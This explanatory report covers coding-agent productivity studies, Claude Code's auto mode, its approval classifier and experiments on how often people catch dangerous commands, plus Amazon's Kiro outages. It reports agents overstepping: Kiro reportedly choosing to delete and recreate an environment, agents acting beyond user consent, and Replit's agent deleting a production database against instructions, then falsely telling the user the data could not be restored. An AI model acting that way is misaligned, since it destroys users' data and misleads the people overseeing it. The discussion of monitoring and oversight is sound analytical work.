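*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known experiment on developers' speed, a randomised trial at METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for five years on average, and AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. As Fortune reported, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because they mostly used the code editor Cursor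 with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are many generations old. But their misjudgement is still a reason to distrust developers' own estimates of the time an agent saves.

When METR continued this research, it ran into a selection problem. Developers have some say over which tasks enter such a study, and if they hold back those they would most dislike doing without AI, the study loses the tasks on which AI helps most and the measured benefit is too small. In a February update, METR (2026) wrote that better compliance would ease the problem, and suggested shorter, more intensive experiments and possibly higher pay. It also planned to use more observational data, noting that Claude Code wrote about 4% of commits, or recorded changes, on GitHub, where many programmers store and share their code. The slowdown found in early 2025 is therefore a poor guide to current agents, and the trial is now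 harder to repeat.

Later studies mostly found gains. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), the same developers did similar tasks with a copilot, which assists while they write, and with an agent. They were more productive with the agent but thought its output should have been easier to understand.

When Cursor added an agent and then made it the default, Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago treated the change as a natural experiment, one in which no researcher assigns anyone to a group. He compared organisations that were Cursor customers before the agent came out with organisations that didn't use Cursor during the period. His main measure was merged pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that have been accepted into its main version. *The productivity impact of coding agents*, a summary by Schulz on Cursor's own site, reports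 39% more merged pull requests, relative to the trend in the comparison group. The size of the pull requests didn't change, developers didn't reverse them significantly more often, and the rate of bug fixes fell slightly.

Other accounts of the same research give different figures. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite an increase of 26%, while a May 2026 review of the evidence places Sarkar's latest version, retitled *AI Agents and Higher-Order Work*, among studies that found gains of 35–40%. The safest estimate is a range of 25–40%. The comparison was also small, with 24 organisations that used Cursor and eight that didn't, according to LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025). Companies that chose Cursor early may have differed from the other eight in ways that also affected how much code they merged.

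After a change is merged, more work remains before a product is released. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub through three generations of AI tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, so that few in the comparison group would already be using AI. The table shows their estimates for developers who had adopted all three.

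| Measure of output | Multiple of the level without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Seventeen times as much code went with only 30% more releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the stages that still depend on people, such as reviewing pull requests and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and human effort stays the same, output at the later stage grows by a factor of

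[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly output responds to the earlier stage. At 0.5, for example, a 1% increase in code initially raises output by 0.5%. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort. Demirer and colleagues estimate it at 0.25, which is low and makes ρ equal to −3. With θ at 0.5, doubling the code raises output at the next stage by 21%. Ten times as much code raises it by 26%, and an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. Output can rise much further only if people can review more code or if less human review is needed.

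These estimates also have limits. Developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so as they start a busy period, which the matching can only partly correct. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Demirer and colleagues could judge quality only indirectly, partly by how much people use new apps. New apps have multiplied in several of the main app marketplaces since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after launch hasn't risen in any of the four marketplaces examined. The extra apps may be worse, or users may not have found them yet.

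Developers' requests to agents have shifted towards these later stages. *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, by Melas-Kyriazi, describes a second study by Cursor and Sarkar, which covered 500 companies from July 2025 to March 2026. Requests about documentation rose by 62%, about architecture (how the parts of a program fit together) by 52% and about code review by 51%, compared with 15% for user interface styling. Developers therefore now use agents to help with review, much of which is needed because of agents.

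### Whether supervisors keep their skill

Developers learn to recognise a bad design largely by writing and repairing programs. If agents do most of the writing, experienced developers may get worse at judging code, and beginners may never become good at it. Even developers who remain excellent programmers can lose their understanding of a particular program because they didn't write it.

Developers already commonly lose familiarity with their code. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues described their understanding of agent-written code as "very surface level". To prevent this, one forum user in Park and colleagues' study periodically rewrites a risky function without the agent "to keep the map in my head", and others write the difficult architectural parts themselves. This is slower than delegating, so a manager who looks only at how much code a team merges could mistake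 it for inefficiency.

There is less evidence on general skill. Anthropic has studied how people acquire coding skills while using AI, and the trade publication ITPro reports that learning depended on how they used it. One group had the AI generate code and then worked out for themselves how it functioned. Another asked for explanations along with the code. Both approaches took longer but helped participants' understanding. If the same holds in ordinary work, developers can keep learning while they use agents, but only by using some of the time that the agents save. The experiment covered a single task, so it can't show how years of delegation affect people who could already program well.

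Requests to Cursor about learning rose by 50% in the second Cursor study, but usage data are suggestive at best. Developers could be using agents to study, or they could be encountering more code they don't understand.

One worry is that junior developers will lose their training. An essay published by Brookings, a US think tank, argues that AI's productivity gains rely on senior experts who learned their craft without it, and that fewer people are now getting the experience needed to succeed them. This is a plausible argument about the next 20 years, but the studies of Cursor and GitHub measure code and requests, not how many beginners employers hire or what those beginners learn.

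Those studies do show that experience affects how people use agents. In Sarkar's data, junior developers were more likely to accept autocomplete suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from the agent. An increase of one standard deviation in years of experience was associated with an acceptance rate about 6% higher than average. Senior developers were also more likely to plan before asking for code. Schulz had expected less experienced people to rely on the agent more, and suggests that senior developers may give it better instructions, pick tasks with clearer boundaries or feel more confident about judging the result. The figures don't show whether any such confidence is justified. The developer who released the Go feature was an experienced user of agents and confident enough to ship the code, but by their own account could not judge Go code.

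## Claude Code and the approval of each action

Most respondents to Stack Overflow's survey said their agents needed approval to make system changes. How much protection this gives depends on whether people read what they approve, and the best evidence on that comes from Claude Code. Until 2026, its default was to ask before every file change and every shell command (a typed instruction to the computer). In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* announced an alternative and conceded that nobody could start a large task under that default and walk away. Developers could turn the prompts off, but then nothing checked the agent's actions. By the autumn, most approvals came from a second AI model. Nearly all the figures on this change come from Anthropic, which benefits when customers can leave its product running longer.

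### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) drew on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other agents that use Anthropic's models. The median Claude Code run lasted about 45 seconds, and this hardly changed over the months studied. But the 99.9th percentile, which one run in a thousand exceeds, rose in three months from under 25 minutes to over 45. It has since fallen a little, perhaps because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February and newcomers give the agent less freedom. The rise was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic concluded that it came only partly from better models and also from users trusting the agent with more.

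Experienced users of Claude Code were less likely to approve each action individually. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times.

Anthropic interpreted this as a change in how users oversee the agent, not as a sign that they had stopped overseeing it. Users who approve every action have little need to interrupt, because they can refuse the next step, while those who let the agent run have to step in when it goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user moves from approver towards observer but can still redirect the agent. Anthropic saw a similar pattern among customers who build their own agents. People were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest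 tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where approving every step is less practical.

This interpretation fits the figures, but so do others. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The two trends are also averages over users with similar experience, so they don't show that people were watching the sessions they had set to auto-approve. The reasons for interrupting also had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user had received enough help to carry on alone. A developer who often interrupts to improve a design could still miss a command that deletes a database.

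Claude also stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. The most common reason it stopped was to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Anthropic considers these stops an important kind of oversight, but acknowledges that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments. Stops that Claude initiates take little effort from users, who only have to answer and don't have to notice the problem first.

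### Run length and task length

A run's length is the time the agent spends working. Task length, which METR uses to compare models, is the time a skilled person would need for the same work. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a skilled person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. The agent might finish such a task in 20 minutes, or it might spend an hour on something a person could do in ten minutes if the program's tests run slowly. As models get faster, runs can become shorter while the tasks get longer.

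Anthropic compared METR's five hours with its own 99.9th percentile, by then about 42 minutes. It warned that the two weren't directly comparable, but still took the gap as a sign that people give models less freedom than the models can handle. The gap is weak evidence for that, since a 42-minute run may well have completed a task that takes a person five hours, and few people would leave an agent alone with work it gets wrong half the time. Figures from Anthropic's staff are more persuasive. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

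These numbers are now old, and Anthropic has replaced Opus 4.5 several times. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes Opus 5 as built for long-running work and practical to leave running for hours. At Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, agents do research overnight and return code for review by morning. Usage has also grown, and a later Anthropic report gives an average of 20 hours a week per Claude Code user, though this doesn't measure how much of that time the agent worked unattended.

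### How the automatic check works

In auto mode, an AI model called a classifier replaces the user in deciding whether to allow or block proposed actions. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code allows reading and searching without consulting the classifier, because they change nothing. It also allows edits inside the project's folder, which a developer can inspect and undo later. The classifier judges most of the rest, including shell commands and requests to outside services.

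The classifier checks actions in two stages. The first is a quick yes-or-no check that leans towards blocking. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, this check alone would have stopped 8.5% of the harmless ones. The second stage reasons about the actions the first one flagged, which reduced false alarms to 0.4%. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't lead it to a bad decision.

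Much of the classifier's job is to judge whether the user has consented. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", meaning old parallel versions of a program. The agent tried to delete the copies on the shared server, although the user may have meant only those on their own machine. In another, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent chose the job with the most similar name, which could have been a colleague's. The classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions of this kind, in which an agent overstepped while trying to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

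Auto mode also nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*. This reduces a kind of oversight that Anthropic had praised in February. A question about what "old branches" means would have prevented the mistake before there was any command to check.

In March, Anthropic described auto mode as a substantial improvement for people who had turned off all prompts and "arguably a regression" for those who reviewed every action carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depended on how many users reviewed actions that carefully.

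### One dangerous command among many prompts

Users' settings suggested that few of them approved every action. Anthropic reported in August that, by June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. Almost half of the active users who worked in a terminal had written a standing permission for some shell commands. Many of these permissions covered any program in a language such as Python, and such a program can do nearly everything a shell command can.

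Users who still received prompts approved 97% of them, up from the 93% that Anthropic had reported in March. This may reflect carelessness, but a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the commands were harmless. Finding out whether users would notice a dangerous command required showing them one.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew it was a coding study but not which behaviour the vendor was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

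| | Person stopped it | Person approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the check and the person would have stopped 943 commands, a catch rate of 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone. People stopped about 15% of the commands that the check blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, which are the ones a second reviewer most needs to catch. They therefore tended to miss the same commands as the check.

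The time needed to gain that extra 0.6 of a percentage point depends on how rare dangerous commands are. Suppose that one command in 10,000 is dangerous and that a person spends five seconds on each prompt. People would then answer about 1.75 million prompts for every dangerous command that they caught and the check missed. That would take roughly 2,400 hours, which is more than a year's full-time work. That time might be worth spending to protect a hospital's records, but not a prototype.

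Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed the same. This is approval fatigue, the loss of attention from answering many approval prompts. But fatigue can't be the main problem, since testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session. If they had stopped commands at the early rate throughout, they would have stopped about 179 instead of 143. Some of the decline could also reflect differences between people who worked through many prompts and people who didn't, unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous prompt at random.

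The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. A developer who recognises the name of the company's customer database may react more strongly to a command that deletes it. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful, but they may have assumed that a test environment couldn't hold anything valuable. So 13.6% is a poor estimate of how often developers catch dangerous commands at work. Still, developers could do several times better than the testers and fall short of the check's 89%.

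Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026. A model graded the harm in each one and how explicitly the user had asked for the action that caused it. Serious harm, comparable to deleting rows from a live database, occurred without the user's explicit request in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode.

This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment. It used only sessions that Anthropic's safety system had already flagged for review, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the system flagged 1,000 with manual approval and 3,000 in auto mode. The same percentages would then mean 63 harmful sessions with manual approval and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would have the worse record overall. We can't tell from Anthropic's percentages whether the real numbers looked like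 this. Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems.

### Bainbridge's irony

Psychologists knew long before AI agents that people are bad at this kind of supervision. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes industrial plants and aircraft where engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the machine and take over if it failed. Companies installed the machine because it could do the job better than the operator, then gave the operator what Bainbridge called the "impossible task" of checking that it was doing the job properly.

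Part of the difficulty is sustaining attention. Drawing on research from 1950, Bainbridge wrote that even highly motivated people can't watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Watching one of Claude Code's 45-minute runs from start to finish would exceed that limit. Plant managers had tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Approval prompts also require a response every time, but clicking "approve" takes even less thought than writing down a number.

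Operators who only monitor also lose the skills they need in an emergency. After years of watching, an experienced operator may be out of practice, and has to take over when something unusual has made the job harder than normal. Bainbridge noted that operators who ran a plant by hand came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who had only been monitoring would have to act without that preparation. A developer who looks up from other work to judge a single shell command is in a similar position, which may be one reason so many testers failed even early in a session.

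This gets worse as automation improves, because the operator has fewer chances to practise. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may require the greatest investment in training. For rare faults that someone must notice quickly, she recommended automatic alarms, and auto mode follows that advice. She also asked who would notice when the alarm system itself wasn't working. Auto mode doesn't solve that problem, because the user sees no prompt when the classifier wrongly allows a command.

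### Overseers who wear out

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Reliable oversight takes attention, critical judgement and knowledge of the work, and they argue that long use of AI erodes all three: "oversight degrades the overseer". They are particularly concerned about users who must pursue their own goals with an agent while judging whether each of its actions is safe.

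Mitchell and colleagues also warn that the problem could reinforce itself, though they haven't shown that it has. Developers train and evaluate AI systems partly on users' reactions. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, and developers treat those approvals as a sign of good work, training will favour agents that produce confident, skimmable summaries, which would make careful review even less likely.

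Their argument combines two effects that call for different remedies. Approval fatigue sets in within hours and probably wears off after a rest. Loss of skill takes much longer, and a break won't reverse it. Anthropic's experiment is evidence only of the first effect. For the second, Mitchell and colleagues rely mainly on research into earlier kinds of automation, chatbots and essay writing, along with developers' own accounts, such as that of the programmer who shipped code in a language they barely knew. Most of this is indirect evidence about people who supervise agents.

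Some of their remedies make approval harder on purpose. A user could record their own decision before seeing the agent's recommendation, or have to say what evidence would change their mind. Other remedies reduce the number of decisions, for example by letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then present all its changes together. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the work without AI. They could also make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving the work, and drop output targets that reward quick approval.

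Mitchell and colleagues also suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether the reviewer catches them, much as Anthropic's vendor did with its testers. A reviewer who missed one might take a break or retrain. Bainbridge had warned against artificially raising a machine's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. This is less of a problem if the employer reveals each planted error soon afterwards, so that reviewers can still judge the agent on its real mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could also use the results to rate staff rather than to improve oversight.

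Breaks and rotation would help only with the part of the problem that fatigue causes. In the experiment, fatigue lowered testers' detection rate from 17% to 5%, a small loss compared with the 83% that fresh testers missed. Giving people more context, or fewer, larger decisions, could do more, but users may resist such changes. Mitchell and colleagues cite early evidence that people dislike systems designed to reduce overreliance. A company that adds friction to its product could lose customers to competitors.

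One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise an action partway through a plan they have to keep in mind. They also doubt that better explanations would be enough, because tired people don't read them closely and a fluent explanation can increase misplaced trust. They say the hope that well-aligned AI will make oversight unnecessary relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated.

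### Judging plans instead of commands

The opposing proposal is for software to check individual actions while people judge the plan beforehand and the result afterwards. Anthropic argued similarly in February that effective oversight means being able to intervene when it matters. It advised regulators against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The two positions overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues also propose automatic checks for properties that need no human judgement. The two sides disagree mainly about whether people will judge the rest well without more support.

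Anthropic found that Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action. A plan is easier to judge because it is written in ordinary language and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier. But the gap between the rates doesn't show how much more attention users pay to plans, because a plan offers more to disagree with than a routine command does. Claude Code's menu also lets users keep planning and say what to change, so many rejections may be requests for another draft.

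A trial with experts gives reason for doubt. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) summarises the trial, in which 50 professional analysts used Claude Code to analyse data and recommend whether to continue a policy. They made four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin explain in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option, and the analysts didn't know about the coin flip. They chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the agent had no influence.

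Both options were reasonable, so the analysts weren't making mistakes, and they might have resisted a bad option. But more than half of them rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When Herdagdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Someone who approves an agent's plan may therefore think they judged it independently when they mostly accepted the agent's judgement. Writing down a preferred approach before reading the plan, as Mitchell and colleagues suggest, would guard against this better than reading the plan more slowly.

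Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee good execution, and reviewing the results has the problems that developers described to Dhanorkar and colleagues. Review can also come too late to reverse some actions, such as publishing data, though a developer can still undo a bad edit. Dividing the work still makes sense, because software is better at noticing dangerous commands and people are better able to say what they wanted. But a person's brief and their review of the finished work then have to be good enough to make up for the steps they no longer see.

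### The new default

Auto mode became the default for new sessions on Claude Code's individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) notes that by late September a new version had made it the default more generally. Anthropic's current documentation says it is the default on every plan and provider for sessions started in a terminal or in the code editor VS Code. But people who had already chosen another mode keep it, administrators can turn auto mode off, and organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start with manual approval.

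When the classifier blocks an action, Claude usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user sees a notification and can retry the action with manual approval. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic, any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, and auto mode resumes once the user approves the action Claude Code asks about. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate from March, an agent would need to take about 5,000 harmless actions to be blocked 20 times by mistake. If a session reaches the limit sooner, there is probably a real problem, or the classifier lacks information about the company's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual cause.

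The classifier also enforces limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push" (don't send changes to the shared copy of the code). Claude can't lift such a limit by deciding that its conditions have been met. But the limit can disappear if compaction removes the message that contained it, which is how Summer Yue's email agent lost its instruction to wait. Anthropic therefore recommends a deny rule, which blocks the action in every mode, for anything that must never happen.

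For high-stakes changes to production systems, the live software that customers use, Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves. People then make the most consequential decisions with less practice, as Bainbridge would have predicted. Rare prompts may get more attention than constant ones, but the testers' poor results early in their sessions suggest that making prompts rare won't be enough on its own. The reviewer also needs to know what the agent has been doing and what the command will affect.

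In late October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its Claude apps on individual and team plans. The August figures apply only to Claude Code, so they don't show how well an automatic check can judge an email or a calendar invitation. The harm from these may depend on who receives them, and the sender can't undo them.

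## Amazon's outages and its rule on senior sign-off

Amazon sells a coding agent called Kiro, and its engineers use AI tools on its live systems. In February and March 2026, the Financial Times linked these tools to two sets of failures. Amazon disputed both accounts, including a report that junior engineers now needed a senior colleague to approve changes made with AI.

### The December disruption

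The first failure was at Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents computing power to other companies. Four people told the Financial Times that in mid-December 2025 engineers let the AI agent Kiro change a system, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours, according to GeekWire's summary of the report. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention, and called the results "entirely foreseeable".

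Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said someone had wrongly set up a role, which is a set of permissions, and that this could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The disruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of AWS's 39 regions. According to a Reuters story in The Standard, that region is in mainland China. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. It called the event brief but didn't say how long it lasted, and its post doesn't address whether Kiro deleted anything. According to PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool*, a spokesperson added that Kiro asks for authorisation before every action by default and that users configure what it may do.

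The Financial Times also reported a second AWS outage involving AI. Amazon called this "entirely false", but a spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened in another part of Amazon. The company was therefore denying only that the event affected AWS.

### A week of retail outages

In early March, Amazon's shopping site had four severe incidents in one week. During one, customers couldn't check out or see prices for six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document for a meeting about the outages first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions.

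NDTV repeats figures for two of the incidents from internal documents that Business Insider obtained. On 2 March, wrong delivery times at checkout led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, and Amazon's AI assistant Q was partly responsible. On 5 March, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone deployed a change without formal documentation and approval.

Amazon responded that the incidents were separate and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon attributed the incident to user error and said its systems had allowed the error to have a broader impact than it should have. It said none of the incidents involved AI-written code or AWS. It also described the meeting as routine, said it had updated its internal guidance, and noted that the Financial Times had already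 corrected some of its initial claims.

Amazon also denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. It told Fortune that junior and mid-level engineers don't need senior sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But the documents describe a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, with two reviewers for each change, more documentation and automated reliability checks. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, called this "controlled friction". According to The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems*, some teams had reportedly been skipping or relaxing two-person review.

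These accounts are compatible if the stricter rules applied to critical systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Such a rule would also make more sense than the reported one, given the losses. If only one incident involved AI, as Amazon says, and it was the one on 2 March, then the outage that lost over 50 times as many orders didn't involve AI. Senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes wouldn't have prevented that outage, but enforcing the existing approval process might have.

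### Who made the mistake

If the Financial Times's account of the December outage is right, it had at least three causes: Kiro chose a drastic repair, someone had set up a role that allowed it, and nobody else had to approve it. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* notes that the AI tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, without mandatory peer review. Amazon has since required peer review for access to production systems. Changing any one of the three might have prevented the outage, so someone looking for a single cause can pick whichever one suits them.

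Amazon blamed the outage on the misconfigured role. An engineer with the same permissions could also have deleted the environment by hand, but the likelihood of that depends on who or what is using the permissions. Suppose an engineer with too much access deletes something vital in one task out of 10,000, and an agent does so in one out of 1,000. With the same misconfigured role, the agent would be ten times as likely to cause an outage. An Amazon spokesperson said the company had seen no "compelling evidence" that incidents are more common with AI tools, according to Briefly's *Amazon insists AI coding isn't source of outages*. Testing this would require failure rates for similar changes made with and without AI, which Amazon didn't give in its replies.

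Blaming the person who gave permission has problems too. The engineer who used Kiro may not have set up the role or known how much it allowed. Someone may have approved the deletion, but people miss most of the dangerous commands that appear among routine approval prompts. An employer that relies on such prompts as its only check bears some responsibility for the result.

The causes of the wiki incident are even more spread out. Someone left the page out of date, the AI tool relied on it, the engineer followed its advice, and the system let one mistake spread. Amazon's distinction between bad AI code and bad AI advice matters for anyone writing a rule, although Last Week in AWS, a newsletter about Amazon's cloud business, mocked the company for it. A rule about AI-written code wouldn't cover a person who acts on an AI's advice, and a rule about AI-assisted changes works only if engineers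 report every time they consult an AI.

Amazon is responsible to its customers in any case, because it built the agent, employed the engineers and decided which checks to require. Deciding what to fix is a separate question, and some fixes are quicker than others. A company can narrow a role or require a second reviewer within days, but improving an agent's judgement takes longer and is harder to verify.

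In July 2025, an agent disobeyed a clearer instruction. Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an app with Replit's agent and had told it to make no more changes without permission. The agent deleted his company's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives, and then wrongly told him that he couldn't restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. Replit could hardly blame the user, since he had forbidden the action, but its main remedy was also to restrict access.

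### Treating a model as an insider

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argues in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that companies should plan for such errors. Engineers can trace the behaviour of traditional software to particular code, he writes, but can't do the same for an AI model. Yet companies give models sensitive data and let them take critical actions. He proposes treating models like powerful insiders, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised", whether or not it is malicious.

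Companies can already limit the damage an insider does by establishing who is acting, restricting that person's privileges, logging what they do and containing the effects. Nadella wants the controls on a model's access and actions to sit outside the model, where it can't bypass them. His seven rules also include an emergency brake (Constantin, 2026, *Nadella wants an emergency brake for AI models that may be compromised*). Josh Epstein of the software company Coder made a similar case in December, saying that agentic coding was outpacing companies' reviews and that governance belonged in a layer agents can't touch (Anthony, 2026, *Agentic coding needs governance below the model, Coder says*).

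On this view, Amazon was right to fix its access controls, but flaws in those controls don't excuse the agent's mistakes, which the controls exist partly to contain. Nadella also writes that companies using a model are still responsible, whatever assurances its provider gives. This is sensible advice, but it also suits Microsoft, which supplies AI to many of those companies. A customer can restrict what an agent may delete but can't retrain it to choose smaller repairs, so the provider should still be responsible for the agent's judgement.

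The comparison with insiders is limited because a thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas employees make different ones.

### When changes arrive faster than reviews

Amazon's remedy in both episodes was peer review, which takes people's time, and agents increase the amount of review needed. Suppose ten developers each submit two changes a day and their reviewers can check 25, so the reviewers keep up. If agents help each developer submit five changes a day, 50 arrive and the backlog grows by 25 a day. After ten working days, 250 changes are waiting, and a new one will wait another ten working days for review. By then, other changes may have altered the same code, and some of the waiting changes will need rework and another review.

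Delays begin before reviewers reach their limit. In the simplest queueing model, where changes arrive at random and some take longer to check than others, the average time from submission to approval is 1/(c − a) days, where c is the number of changes reviewers can check in a day and a is the number that arrive. If reviewers can check 25 changes a day, approval takes an average of a fifth of a day when 20 arrive and a full day when 24 arrive. A 20% rise in submissions makes the delay five times as long, so a team that was coping well can fall behind with little warning.

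Measurements from 2025 suggest that this happens in practice. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, analysed activity data from more than 10,000 developers on 1,255 teams for *The AI Productivity Paradox*. Teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests, but review time rose 91%. The pull requests were much larger on average, so growing queues may explain only part of the increase. These are correlations, and teams that adopted AI heavily may have differed in other ways.

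DORA, a Google research programme, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for its 2025 report. Greater AI adoption went with more delivered changes, but also with more instability, which DORA measures by how often changes fail in production and how much unplanned rework they cause. A year earlier, DORA had also linked AI adoption to more instability, but to fewer delivered changes. The survey relies on respondents' own estimates and can't show that AI caused the failures. Sarkar's study of Cursor's customers, by contrast, found no significant rise in reversed changes. Both the Faros and the DORA figures predate the current generation of agents.

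### Ways to shorten the queue

The table applies five policies to the team with 50 changes a day and enough time for 25 reviews.

| Policy | Human reviews needed per day | Changes that nobody reads |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer for every change | 50 | 0 |
| Two reviewers for every change | 100 | 0 |
| Two reviewers for the 10 riskiest changes only | 20 | 40 |
| One reviewer for a random half | 25 | 25 |
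| Automatic review, with one person for the 15 changes it flags | 15 | 35 |

Hiring more reviewers is the simplest solution, but the team would have to double its review capacity to keep up, and reviewers need to know the code. If the developers do the extra reviews themselves, they have less time to direct agents. Requiring two reviewers per change would make the queue much longer. With 25 reviews a day, the team could approve only 12 or 13 changes, fewer than the 20 it submitted before it had agents. Letting only senior engineers approve changes would reduce capacity further. This is a good reason to apply such rules only to critical systems, as Amazon's reset reportedly did.

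A team has time to check changes according to their risk if it can tell which ones are risky. The team that runs Kiro's servers uses a similar approach for an agent that investigates alarms. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning. Within 14 minutes, the agent had produced a diagnosis with evidence and a recommended next step, and the engineer on call only had to read it and decide what to do. Of the agent's tool calls, 96.9% only read data, so the team can limit its controls to the other 3.1%. But an agent that only reads data can still mislead the person who acts on its findings, as happened with the outdated wiki.

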